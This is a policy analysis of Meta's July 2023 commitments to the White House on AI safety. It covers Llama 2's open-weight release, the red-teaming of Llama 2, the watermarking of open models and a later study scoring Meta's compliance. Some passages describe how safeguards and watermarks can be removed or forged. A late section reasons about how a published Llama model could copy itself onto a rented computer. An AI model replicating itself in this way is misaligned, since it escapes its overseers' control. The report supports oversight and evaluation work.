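# Meta's July 2023 Statement Joining the White House Voluntary AI Commitments

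## What did Meta say and sign on 21 July 2023?

On 21 July 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted eight voluntary commitments on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden's White House had arranged. Six other American companies accepted the same text: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments, which are not legally binding, cover testing AI models before release, guarding them against theft, marking the pictures and sound they generate, and telling the public about their faults. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, went to the White House for the announcement and issued a short statement welcoming it.

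Meta gave away models of a kind that most of the other companies in the group kept to themselves. Three days before the White House meeting, it put the weights of its newest language model, Llama 2, on the internet. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps GPT-4's weights on servers it controls, so people send the model questions and OpenAI can refuse a request or close an account. A model whose weights the public can download is called an open-weight model, whatever limits its licence sets. Meta calls such models "open source".

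### From the LLaMA leak to Llama 2

In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA, a text-generating model, only to researchers who applied for access. The Verge reported that on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a downloadable copy on the message board 4chan, and it spread. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, no language model that powerful had been available to the public before.

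Two senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about this in June. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse such as spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. Meta's vetting of applicants seemed to have been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), the press release Hawley's office issued with the letter.

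Six weeks later Meta dropped the vetting. On 18 July Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, with the weights of both the basic model and the versions tuned for conversation. ETCentric's *Meta Unveils Llama 2 LLM with Microsoft as Preferred Partner* noted that the models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters (roughly, the numbers a model learns in training). Meta argued that openness made the technology safer because thousands of outside developers could stress-test a model and find its problems quickly.

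Meta wrote its own licence for the model. The licence incorporated an acceptable use policy, which listed prohibited uses, and Meta gave an email address for reporting breaches. Meta's control was contractual, so it could object to misuse it heard about but could not switch off a copy running on someone else's computer.

Meta also announced that its own staff and outside contractors had red-teamed the conversational versions, meaning they had tried to make the models behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities. So Meta had already published an account of doing some of the testing described in the first commitment by the time Clegg reached the White House.

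### The eight commitments

Meta joined the talks late. According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, four companies "at the forefront of AI innovation", in May. By July the group had grown to seven companies. Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives to the July meeting, while Meta sent Clegg.

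In a six-minute speech, transcribed in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" and said that managing the risks would also take new laws, regulations and oversight.

The companies accepted a White House document of a few pages, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Its list of commitments does not include any company's name as a signatory; the seven names are in the fact sheet. The commitments fall under the headings of safety, security and trust, and they use three technical terms. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A watermark is a visible or hidden mark in generated content that identifies it as AI-made. Provenance data does a similar job, but it is attached to the file rather than placed in the picture or recording, and it records how the content was made.

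| | Heading | Subject | What it asks of a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Red-teaming | Test major new models for dangerous abilities and social harms, with outside experts as well as staff |
| 2 | Safety | Sharing information | Set up or join a forum for exchanging safety standards and warnings with other companies and governments |
| 3 | Security | Protecting weights | Guard unreleased model weights like its most valuable trade secrets, against hackers and insiders |
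| 4 | Security | Outside reports of flaws | Run a bug bounty, contest or prize for people who find weaknesses in its AI systems |
| 5 | Trust | Marking AI content | Build watermarks or provenance data into AI-made sound and images, and offer a tool for checking them |
| 6 | Trust | Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model: its abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests |
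| 7 | Trust | Research on social risks | Give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy |
| 8 | Trust | Public benefit | Support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about AI |

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. An outsider can find out whether a company runs a bug bounty or published a report with its latest model. It is much harder to say what would break the seventh or eighth, because they require effort without specifying how much. Commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful than any released by July 2023, and the companies intend all the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force.

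Even the firmer commitments have gaps. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early analysis for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien noted that the fifth commitment covers sound and images but apparently not text, which would leave out what Llama 2 produces. They also found nothing on how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaching the wording of the commitments. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) similarly noted on the day of the announcement that companies had to report risks such as bias but did not have to remove them.

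### The Clegg statement

No copy of the statement has been found in Meta's newsroom, so its wording comes from press reports. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* has the fullest version, at five sentences and about ninety words. The parts quoted by Bloomberg Government and The Verge match it.

Meta opens the statement by welcoming the "White House-led process" and saying it is pleased to make the commitments alongside others in the industry. This is the only sentence in which Meta commits to anything, and it does so by referring to the White House text.

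Clegg then called the commitments "an important first step in ensuring responsible guardrails are established for AI". The White House also used the phrase "first step", but its document named binding obligations, new laws and enforcement as the later steps. Clegg did not say who should establish the guardrails or whether they should be law. In October 2023, Meta repeated the sentence several times, almost word for word, in a written account of its safety policies that it sent to the British government for the UK AI Safety Summit (Meta, 2023).

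The next claim is that the commitments "create a model for other governments to follow". This had some basis, since the White House had consulted twenty governments, including Australia and the UK, and wanted an international code of conduct. But Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out that the European Union was not on the list. The European Parliament had passed a draft AI law the month before. For a government already writing a law, voluntary commitments were a weaker model than its own draft, or at best a stopgap until the law took effect.

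Clegg ends the statement by saying that AI should benefit all of society, that companies need to build and deploy it responsibly, and that as new models appear "tech companies should be transparent about how their systems work" and collaborate with government, academics and civil society. The second commitment (a forum) and the sixth (public reports) address the same topics more precisely. Clegg says how tech companies in general should behave but doesn't describe what Meta would do next.

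The statement names no model, sets no deadline and includes no measure that anyone could check later. It also does not mention open release, although Meta had published Llama 2 that same week and was publicly arguing that open release made AI safer. It would be unfair to read too much into these omissions, because a ninety-word press statement has little room for detail and the Llama 2 announcement had described red-teaming, a guide for developers and a use policy. But Meta did not connect the two, so readers of the Clegg statement could not tell whether Meta thought the commitments applied to Llama 2 or would apply to its successor.

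### What the other companies said

Microsoft went furthest, publishing both a blog post, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, and a separate paper with fourteen commitments of its own. In the paper, Microsoft (2023) promised to attach signed provenance data to images from Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, and expected to finish the engineering by the end of 2023. For any highly capable model it trained itself, it would write a safety plan before training began and bring in outside experts to red-team the model. It also promised a transparency report every year. Some of the fourteen commitments are weaker than they look because they only offer support for things a government would have to build, such as a licensing regime or a national registry of high-risk systems, but critics could later hold Microsoft to the rest.

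The same paper describes a joint pledge that bears on Clegg's line about collaboration. Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to work with federal agencies on a forum for safety standards and to update the White House at the end of the year, but Meta was not part of that pledge. Five days after the announcement, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Ee and O'Brien remarked that Meta, Amazon and Inflection were missing from it.

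Google's *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together* gives fewer dates but mentions an expanded bug bounty, a red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker convention the following month, and watermarking that would come "soon" to its latest models. The Verge's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI reveal their safety plans following White House summit* reports that Meta had also agreed to put a model through the DEF CON event. Clegg did not mention this agreement, which would have been the most concrete detail in his statement.

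OpenAI and Anthropic are closer comparisons. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* has a few general paragraphs and no new measures, but OpenAI reprinted the commitments in full below them, so the exact wording of its promise was on its own website. The Verge judged Anthropic's statement the least descriptive of the group. That seems harsh compared with Meta's, because Anthropic at least said it would share plans on cybersecurity, red-teaming and "responsible scaling" in the coming weeks.

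### No monitor, no penalty

The White House appointed nobody to check on the companies, and The Verge reported that a company that broke its promises would face no consequences. O'Brien and Miller (2023) observed in the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some commitments call for third-party oversight without identifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The administration did not hide these limits, and its own document describes the commitments as only a first step towards enforceable obligations.

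Most early reactions from outside government welcomed the announcement but also called for laws. *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), from the campaign group Accountable Tech, praised the White House but called voluntary safeguards "no substitute" for legislation and executive action. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. Michael Depp, a researcher at the security think tank CNAS (2023), described the commitments as part of a series of mostly nonbinding statements from the administration.

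James Steyer of the children's media group Common Sense Media told the Associated Press that, going by history, many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk" after pledging to act responsibly.

Others thought the norms were worth having even without enforcement. The philosopher Toby Ord called the deal a "modest, but necessary, step" in comments that Common Dreams (2023) collected, and the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich called it a big step forward. The Center for AI Safety strongly supported the deal in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, singling out the testing for dangerous capabilities, and hoped that binding measures would follow.

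Another complaint was that the companies had promised little beyond what they were already doing. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that they might already be following most of the commitments. A White House official had told reporters that the commitments would in some cases change what companies did. In its October answer, Meta said it had joined because the commitments reflected things it had been "building into our products for years", which fits the complaint better than the official's claim.

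The gap Ee and O'Brien found on open release probably mattered most for Meta. The seven companies disagreed about whether to publish the weights of their best models, and the text they all accepted gives no method for deciding.

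## How did Meta apply the commitments to models whose weights it publishes?

As written, the third commitment allows Meta to release Llama 2's weights, even though Meta promised to guard model weights like trade secrets. The commitment covers theft and leaks and does not restrict deliberate publication.

### What the third commitment protects

In the White House text, companies agree to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They will limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and store the weights securely enough to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". These measures guard against theft and leaks. Weights are no longer unreleased once a company publishes them, and a release the company chose is not unsanctioned, because the text gives nobody else the power to approve or forbid it.

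The detailed wording under the heading refers only to unreleased weights. It gives little support to the reading that "proprietary and unreleased" covers two groups of weights, with Llama 2 in the first because Meta licenses it and so keeps it proprietary.

The fact sheet comes closer to restricting open release. The White House wrote in it that the companies agreed weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". This condition does not appear in the list of commitments. It is weak because it requires a company to consider security risks before publishing weights but sets no level of risk at which the company should withhold them.

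### Why Llama 2 fell outside the scope clause

A scope clause near the top of the list narrows the commitments further. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The limit appears in the detailed wording of five of the eight commitments: those on red-teaming, protecting weights, outside reports of flaws, marking AI content and public reporting.

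Llama 2 was well below the commitments' capability threshold. Meta's paper on the model, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), compares the largest version's scores with those of closed competing models.

| Test | What it measures | Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 (large) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 68.9 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
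| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 56.8 | 57.1 | 80.7 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 29.9 | 48.1 | not given | 67.0 |

Meta's researchers acknowledged that there was "still a large gap" between Llama 2 and both GPT-4 and the large version of PaLM 2. On these three tests, Llama 2 did not quite match GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model. The commitments would not have covered Llama 2 even with higher scores, because it was already public on 21 July and was therefore one of the released models that a new model had to beat.

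So the commitments on particular models did not apply to Llama 2. They would not have applied to its successor either if that model had also been less powerful than GPT-4. A model closer to GPT-4 would be harder to judge, because the White House never defined "overall more powerful". For example, a model that was better than GPT-4 at mathematics but worse at programming could be classified either way.

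In September 2023 the White House published a second version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which kept the wording of the third commitment but changed the scope clause. In this version, the model-specific commitments apply to models more powerful than the most advanced one produced by "the company making the commitment". This changes little for a company at the frontier, but it would have brought any model better than Meta's own best into scope, however far it was behind GPT-4.

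The September version names no companies, and there is no good evidence that it bound Meta. In a March 2024 submission to a US agency, Meta cited the commitments with the July date but linked to the September file. Meta may have accepted the new text, or the footnote may just have been careless. Meta's October 2023 answer to the British government suggests that it was still relying on the July text. Meta said there that it had signed in July and referred to "frontier AI systems as defined in the White House Commitments", and only the July scope clause uses the word "frontier".

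### The objections from Fortune and GovAI

Four days after the White House meeting, Fortune's AI editor asked Meta how it reconciled the promise about weights with its support for open release. *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge* (Kahn, 2023) reports that a spokesperson repeated the company's argument that openness makes models safer. The spokesperson added that Meta's own experts and "select external partners" had tested Llama 2 and that Meta had given it guardrails against criminal and hateful uses.

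Kahn expected Meta to publish future models and say that it had "considered the security risks", which would meet the fact sheet's condition without making anybody safer. He also argued that a repeat of the LLaMA leak would "clearly violate the pledge". That is too strong, because a model of LLaMA's power would be out of scope, and Meta committed to taking precautions against leaks but did not promise that the precautions would always work. A leak would still be evidence of poor precautions, and a company that had sent unreleased frontier weights to outside researchers after light vetting would struggle to defend itself.

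Ee and O'Brien, writing for GovAI, criticized the missing rules for release and asked specifically whether senior staff must see the red-teaming results before approving a model, and whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one that might still change. The second question is particularly important for open-weight models because the company can't correct a mistake in copies people have already downloaded, as it could if it hosted the model on its own servers.

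Meta trained a Llama 2 model with 34 billion parameters but delayed its release, though no commitment required it to. In a footnote, Touvron and colleagues attributed the delay to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". This is decent evidence that testing was a real step in Meta's process, but it doesn't show what Meta would do if it completed the testing and the results were bad.

### Meta's October 2023 answer

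Meta gave its fullest account of its practice three months later. Before its AI Safety Summit, the British government had asked leading AI companies to describe their policies in nine areas, which its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists. These areas overlap heavily with the White House commitments. Meta's response quoted the commitments at several points and took most of its examples from Llama 2. Because the scope clause excluded that model, the examples show how Meta wanted people to understand the commitments, but not whether it had complied with them.

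**Protecting weights.** For unreleased frontier models, Meta repeated the third commitment almost word for word, but in the future tense, saying it "will limit access" and "will have in place" a programme against insider threats. By March 2024 Meta wrote that it had such a programme. It also added a time limit, saying it would restrict internal access until it had finished its pre-release assessment. Read literally, this is a little looser than the commitment, which protects weights until their release. But it describes Meta's practice well, since the company keeps the weights secret while it tests a model and publishes them if it is satisfied.

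The red-teaming of Llama 2 had involved more than 350 people, including experts in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Touvron and colleagues measured progress by the number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a harmful answer. For the smallest chat model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. All of the red-teaming examined the model's answers in English.

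Meta also tested whether the model could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In its paper, Meta reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". This is plausible for a model so far behind GPT-4, but outsiders can't check it because Meta did not describe the tests or say what it found and fixed.

The most public test took place at DEF CON in August 2023, where, by Meta's count, over 2,500 hackers probed models from Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others. Meta presented this as external red-teaming of Llama 2. But the model had been online since July, so the findings came too late to affect the decision to release it, though they could improve later models.

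In answer to the second commitment, which calls for a forum for sharing information, Meta listed material it had published with Llama 2: a launch page, a research paper, a model card (a summary of a model's design, uses and limits), the licence and a Responsible Use Guide for developers. This material is useful and reaches many more people than a closed forum would, but it is closer to the public reports that the sixth commitment asks for. Publication is also poorly suited to the most sensitive warnings, such as one about a new way round a model's safeguards, which a company may want to share with its rivals and the government first.

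The guide leaves much of the safety work to developers who build on the model. *Responsible Use* (2023), an analysis by the Washington think tank New America, found that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers" and that even well-meaning developers might struggle to follow such general advice. It recommended adding worked examples and more guidance on choosing a narrow use, since a chatbot that answers only questions about colleges is easier to keep safe than one that answers anything. New America was otherwise friendly to open models and thought Meta was asking a lot of developers, but not too much.

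**Reporting flaws and misuse.** Meta listed four channels for Llama 2: a page on the code-sharing site GitHub for problems with the model, a form for risky output, its existing security page for bugs, and its email address for breaches of the use policy. The fourth commitment is to give outsiders an incentive to report problems, but Meta mentioned no reward for reporting harmful output.

The British government had also asked companies how they monitor misuse after release. Meta replied only "See response above", referring to the reporting channels. Meta could do more to monitor its own chatbots, and it said staff reviewed the responses that users flagged.

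Meta put a visible watermark on images generated by its Meta AI assistant and said it was starting to add provenance data to the files. Both measures apply to a product that Meta runs itself.

One of the nine areas was "responsible capability scaling", meaning a plan for managing risk as models become more capable. Meta replied with a description of its research teams and principles. It did not name any capability that would lead it to stop work on a model or keep the weights private. It set out such limits only later, in its Frontier AI Framework.

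### Does openness make models safer?

Meta gave its full argument in March 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was preparing a report to the president on open-weight models. Meta repeated its claim that outside scrutiny makes models safer, and gave BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot, as an example. Researchers found ways to trick BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to such tricks.

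Meta also argued that closed models are less secure than they appear, because employees can leak weights and hackers can steal them. It further argued that an open model's danger should be measured by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. For instance, criminals sent phishing emails long before language models existed, so a model that writes them may add little harm.

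Meta did not claim that every model should be open. It had published only a demonstration and a paper for Audiobox, which generates voices, because of the risk of impersonation. It had also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity, and it suggested giving very advanced models to researchers first.

The main objection is that publication is permanent, and Meta conceded most of the facts behind it. It told the NTIA that the developer of an open model "can't issue patches", and that a capable and determined opponent could overcome any technical means it knew of for regaining control of published weights. It also accepted that a skilled developer can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Meta had also published Llama 2's base models, which lack the chat versions' safety training, with a warning that their users should take extra care.

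These concessions weaken Meta's comparison with open-source software, on which it relies heavily. When someone finds a security flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it. Meta can respond to a flaw in Llama 2 by training a better Llama or releasing a filter to run alongside the old one, but a person who wants to exploit the flaw can keep using the old copy. With BlenderBot, for example, the correction went into the next model. Outside scrutiny makes later models safer and helps developers who want to be safe, but it does little about people who don't.

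The argument from leaks has a similar weakness. Publishing a model's weights guarantees their release, whereas a closed model's weights only might leak, and until they do its owner can watch for abuse and close accounts. Meta itself noted that a company can check outputs and vet users when it provides access through its own servers.

Marginal risk is Meta's best argument for publishing weights, and it is a good argument for Llama 2. If a model is no better than GPT-3.5 and adds almost nothing to what an attacker can already do, it matters much less that nobody can recall it. But the argument depends on the model being weak relative to what is already available, and the White House wrote its commitments for models stronger than anything then released. For those models, Meta must rely almost entirely on its tests before publication to prevent harm. Meta seems to have understood this, since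 it told the NTIA that it had engaged outside specialists, particularly in chemical and biological risks, to help test its future large models.

### Watermarks in downloaded models

Marking AI-made images is also harder once a model is public. The usual method is to add a watermark after the image is generated. This works on a company's own servers, where users receive only the finished image, but someone who has downloaded the program can skip that step. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator in which deleting one line of code disables the watermark.

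Fernandez and colleagues, who worked at Meta and the French research institute Inria, put the mark inside the model instead. Their method is for latent diffusion models, which first compose an image in a compressed form and then use a component called a decoder to turn it into pixels. It has two stages:

1. The researchers train two small networks together. One hides a 48-bit message in a picture, and the other learns to read the message even after cropping or compression. They then discard the first network and keep the reader.
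2. They choose a fixed 48-bit signature and briefly retrain the decoder. The training penalises the decoder when the reader fails to recover the signature, and also when the picture differs visibly from what the original decoder would have made. This takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

Afterwards the decoder can't produce a normal picture without also producing the signature, so there is no separate step to skip. To check an image, the reader extracts 48 bits and counts how many match. An unmarked picture should match each bit half the time by chance. If the threshold is 41 matches, the chance of a false alarm is

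$$\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i}\frac{1}{2^{48}} \approx 3\times10^{-7},$$

or about three in ten million.

With a stricter threshold, set for one false alarm in a billion, the method detected 99% of unaltered images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their size, and 65% of images that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. The researchers measured the detection rates, but the false-alarm rate was too small to measure directly, so they calculated it from the formula.

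The mark also survives a common kind of customisation. People often retrain an open image model on their own pictures, for example to make it draw their dog. Meta's *Stable Signature* (2023), a blog post about the research, explained that the usual techniques don't change the decoder, which holds the mark. Later work supports this choice by showing that retraining can weaken a mark placed in the part of the model that composes the image. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), researchers trained marks into that part and then retrained it on 50 unmarked pictures. With the more aggressive settings, the share of bits they could read correctly fell to 70% in one model and 65% in another, where guessing would give 50%.

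Fernandez and colleagues found that trying to train Stable Signature's mark out of the decoder tended to damage the pictures, but that an attacker who obtained the reader could erase the mark from an image or forge it on a real photograph. The reader therefore has to stay secret. A company can still offer the tool that the fifth commitment asks for, which checks whether content came from the company's system, by running the check on its own servers.

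The method was a promising way to mark images from open models, but in October 2023 it was still research. Meta said it was "exploring" how to use the method in its own models and warned that it did not extend to image generators that lack a latent stage. Two weeks later, Meta did not mention the method in the part of its answer to the British government about identifying AI content.

Text is even harder to watermark, because the usual methods nudge the model's choice of words as it writes, and people who run an open model control that process. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that put the mark in the weights and found that none was durable against ordinary changes such as retraining, merging two models or compressing one to save memory. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *OpenStamp* (2026) includes tests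 of how well marks in the smallest version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, survive retraining and compression. It also notes that after a model is retrained to follow instructions, a mark can stay strong in general text but weaken in the model's answers to instructions.

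## Which commitments had Meta kept by the end of 2024?

By the end of 2024, Meta could show publicly that it had done about two-thirds of what the commitments asked. The most detailed check on the companies so far, by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It gave Meta 20 points out of 30, or 66.7%. The 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024 averaged 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Meta tied with Amazon for fifth place.

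### How the scoring worked

The White House text doesn't specify what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues turned 30 short passages from it into yes-or-no tests, which they called indicators. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators. For example, a company passes the indicator on "empowering trust and safety teams" if it names such a team and shows that the team has the resources or authority to deal with risks.

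The researchers scored the seven companies that signed in July 2023, eight that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks, journalism and outside research. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, which for Meta was Llama 3.3. They did not check whether each flagship fell within the commitments' scope clause, so a point lost over Llama 3.3 does not necessarily mean that Meta broke a commitment.

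A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish what they do, so a company could keep the others in private and still score badly. They still thought the method was fair because the companies had made their promises in public and could probably disclose more without harming themselves.

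Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which is generous. There are only two possible scores, and the companies won roughly half the points, so two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, comes out at roughly

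$$\frac{0.756-0.50}{1-0.50}\approx 0.51,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. (This assumes that both scorers gave points about as often as the final scores do.) If Meta was typical, the two scorers initially disagreed about seven of its 30 indicators. A gap of one or two points between companies means very little.

| Commitment | Meta | OpenAI | Where Meta lost points |
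|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2/3 | 3/3 | No evidence of tests for some listed dangers |
| Sharing information | 3/4 | 4/4 | No private channel to government |
| Protecting weights | 0/3 | 2/3 | No evidence of security controls, insider-threat detection or limits on access |
| Outside reports of flaws | 1/2 | 2/2 | No separate bounty for AI |
| Marking AI content | 4/4 | 4/4 | None |
| Public reporting | 5/7 | 5/7 | Nothing on bias, no results from adversarial testing |
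| Research on social risks | 3/4 | 3/4 | No evidence of an empowered trust and safety team |
| Public benefit | 2/3 | 2/3 | No programme explaining AI to citizens |
| **Total** | **20/30** | **25/30** | |

Meta scored the same as OpenAI on all four commitments that the White House listed under trust. Its overall score was five points lower entirely because of the safety and security commitments.

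In July 2024, a year after the announcement, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence on information sharing, flaw reporting by outsiders and public reporting. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw "some good practices" in how the companies handled their own products, but thought they were nowhere near good governance or the protection of rights at large. The newsletter Transformer published a more specific review the same month, with some findings about Meta.

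### Red-teaming without a self-replication test

Meta received two of the three points for red-teaming. Its staff had tested for misuse, social harms and threats to national security, and it had used outside experts and taken part in the DEF CON event.

Meta lost the third point because the first commitment lists dangers that testers must give "significant attention", and Meta did not appear to cover them all. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it tested whether its models could copy themselves or what they could do when connected to tools and other systems. Only Anthropic and OpenAI received this point. The researchers' source for Meta's zero is the October 2023 answer, which was more than a year old by their cut-off and mostly described Llama 2.

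More recent evidence supports at least half of that finding. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, said that Meta and Microsoft did not seem to test for self-replication. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company had no specific test for it, but said Meta did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which one could regard as a precursor to self-replication.

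That is only a partial answer, because a test of cyber skills could miss how a Llama model would copy itself. A closed model would probably need hacking skills to steal its own weights from the company's servers. Llama's weights are already public, so a Llama model would mainly need to get hold of a computer, perhaps by renting one, and install itself. The missing test is one of the better-supported shortfalls in Meta's record because Meta confirmed it, although the commitment strictly required the test only for models powerful enough to fall within the scope clause.

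### Does publishing count as sharing information?

Meta earned two of its three points for sharing information by joining the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in May 2024, ten months after it accepted the commitments. The third point came from the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-backed group that all 16 companies had joined. Without the two Forum points, Meta would have scored 18 out of 30, or 60%.

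These points are also weak evidence that Meta shared anything. Wang and colleagues cite no warning that Meta passed on, and awarded the points because the Forum gives its members a way to exchange information privately. Joining satisfies the part of the second commitment that asks companies to "establish or join a forum", but the commitment also asks them to work towards sharing information about risks, which membership only makes possible.

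Meta lost the remaining point, for sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, because they had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Meta had no such agreement, and in June 2026 the White House was still urging it to submit models for review, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

Meta argued that it had met the second commitment by publishing material about what its models could and could not do. Wang and colleagues rejected this, counting that material towards public reporting instead and giving points for information sharing only when a company shared more than was already public. They applied the same rule to Salesforce, which had published more than twenty articles.

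Wang and colleagues have the better argument, because on Meta's reading the second commitment would add very little to the sixth. The wording is compatible with Meta's reading, though, since it mentions sharing information "among companies and governments" but does not require the information to be secret, and anything Meta publishes reaches both. The disagreement affects only the point for government, because Meta received the other three. Accepting Meta's view would raise its total to 21, or 70%.

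### The zero for protecting weights

Meta lost more points on the third commitment than on any other: one each for security controls, insider-threat detection and limits on access. Wang and colleagues found no specific statement that Meta had security controls for the weights of its Llama models. They found only an intention to address insider threats, which Meta stated in its October 2023 answer. They gave the same sentence about insider threats as their reason for the zero on access, which looks like a copying mistake.

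Microsoft earned two of these three points, both based on its answer to the same British request. Microsoft had described controls that it already used, whereas Meta described what it would do. Microsoft's flagship model in the study, Phi-4, also has downloadable weights, so a company with an open-weight model could still score points.

The researchers seem to have missed a company document in Meta's favour. Meta told the NTIA about its insider-threat programme in a March 2024 submission, which predates the cut-off but is not among the paper's sources. Anthropic got the insider-threat point by indicating that its security standard included an insider-risk programme, so Meta probably deserved it too. That correction alone would bring Meta's total to 21.

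A larger question is whether these indicators suit Meta at all. Companies whose flagship models produce no sound or pictures received full marks for watermarking, since they had nothing to mark. Wang and colleagues made no similar allowance for published weights, although nobody needs to steal Llama 3.3 when anyone can download it. The effect of an allowance is easy to work out from the published scores:

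- If the three indicators are left out, Meta has 20 points out of 27, or 74%. Microsoft would have exactly the same score, and OpenAI would have 23 out of 27, or 85%.
- If Meta receives all three points by default, it has 23 out of 30, or 77%, level with Google's published score.

But the comparison with watermarking is weak, because a company that makes only text never has pictures to mark, whereas Meta holds unreleased weights every time it trains a model. The third commitment protects weights during that period. A thief who took them before Meta had finished testing could use a model that Meta might have decided to change or withhold, as it did with Audiobox. The leak of the first LLaMA shows that the risk was realistic. Giving Meta all three points would credit it with precautions it had not shown it took.

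Leaving the indicators out is easier to defend, but it would still hide a gap in what Meta disclosed. Wang and colleagues accept that describing security measures in too much detail can weaken them, but they also note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure was evidently possible. The original score, perhaps with one more point for the insider-threat programme, is therefore the fairest of these figures.

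Meta scored zero for protecting weights in both versions of the paper, but the average across the 16 companies differs. It is 16.7% in the full version. In the shorter version that Wang and colleagues presented at a conference, it is 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir's score. In their detailed notes, the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models, but they gave it none in their summary of the scores. The companies have 8 of 48 possible points (16.7%) if Palantir gets zero, and 11 (22.9%) if it gets three.

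### A bug bounty that leaves out jailbreaks

Meta had extended its bug bounty programme, which covered privacy and security flaws, to its large language models. This earned it one of the two points for outside reports, but it missed the other because it had not set up a separate bounty, contest or prize for AI.

This looks harsh given the fourth commitment, under which companies agreed to set up such a scheme "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that chose one could keep the commitment and still score only half. On the wording alone, Meta kept this commitment.

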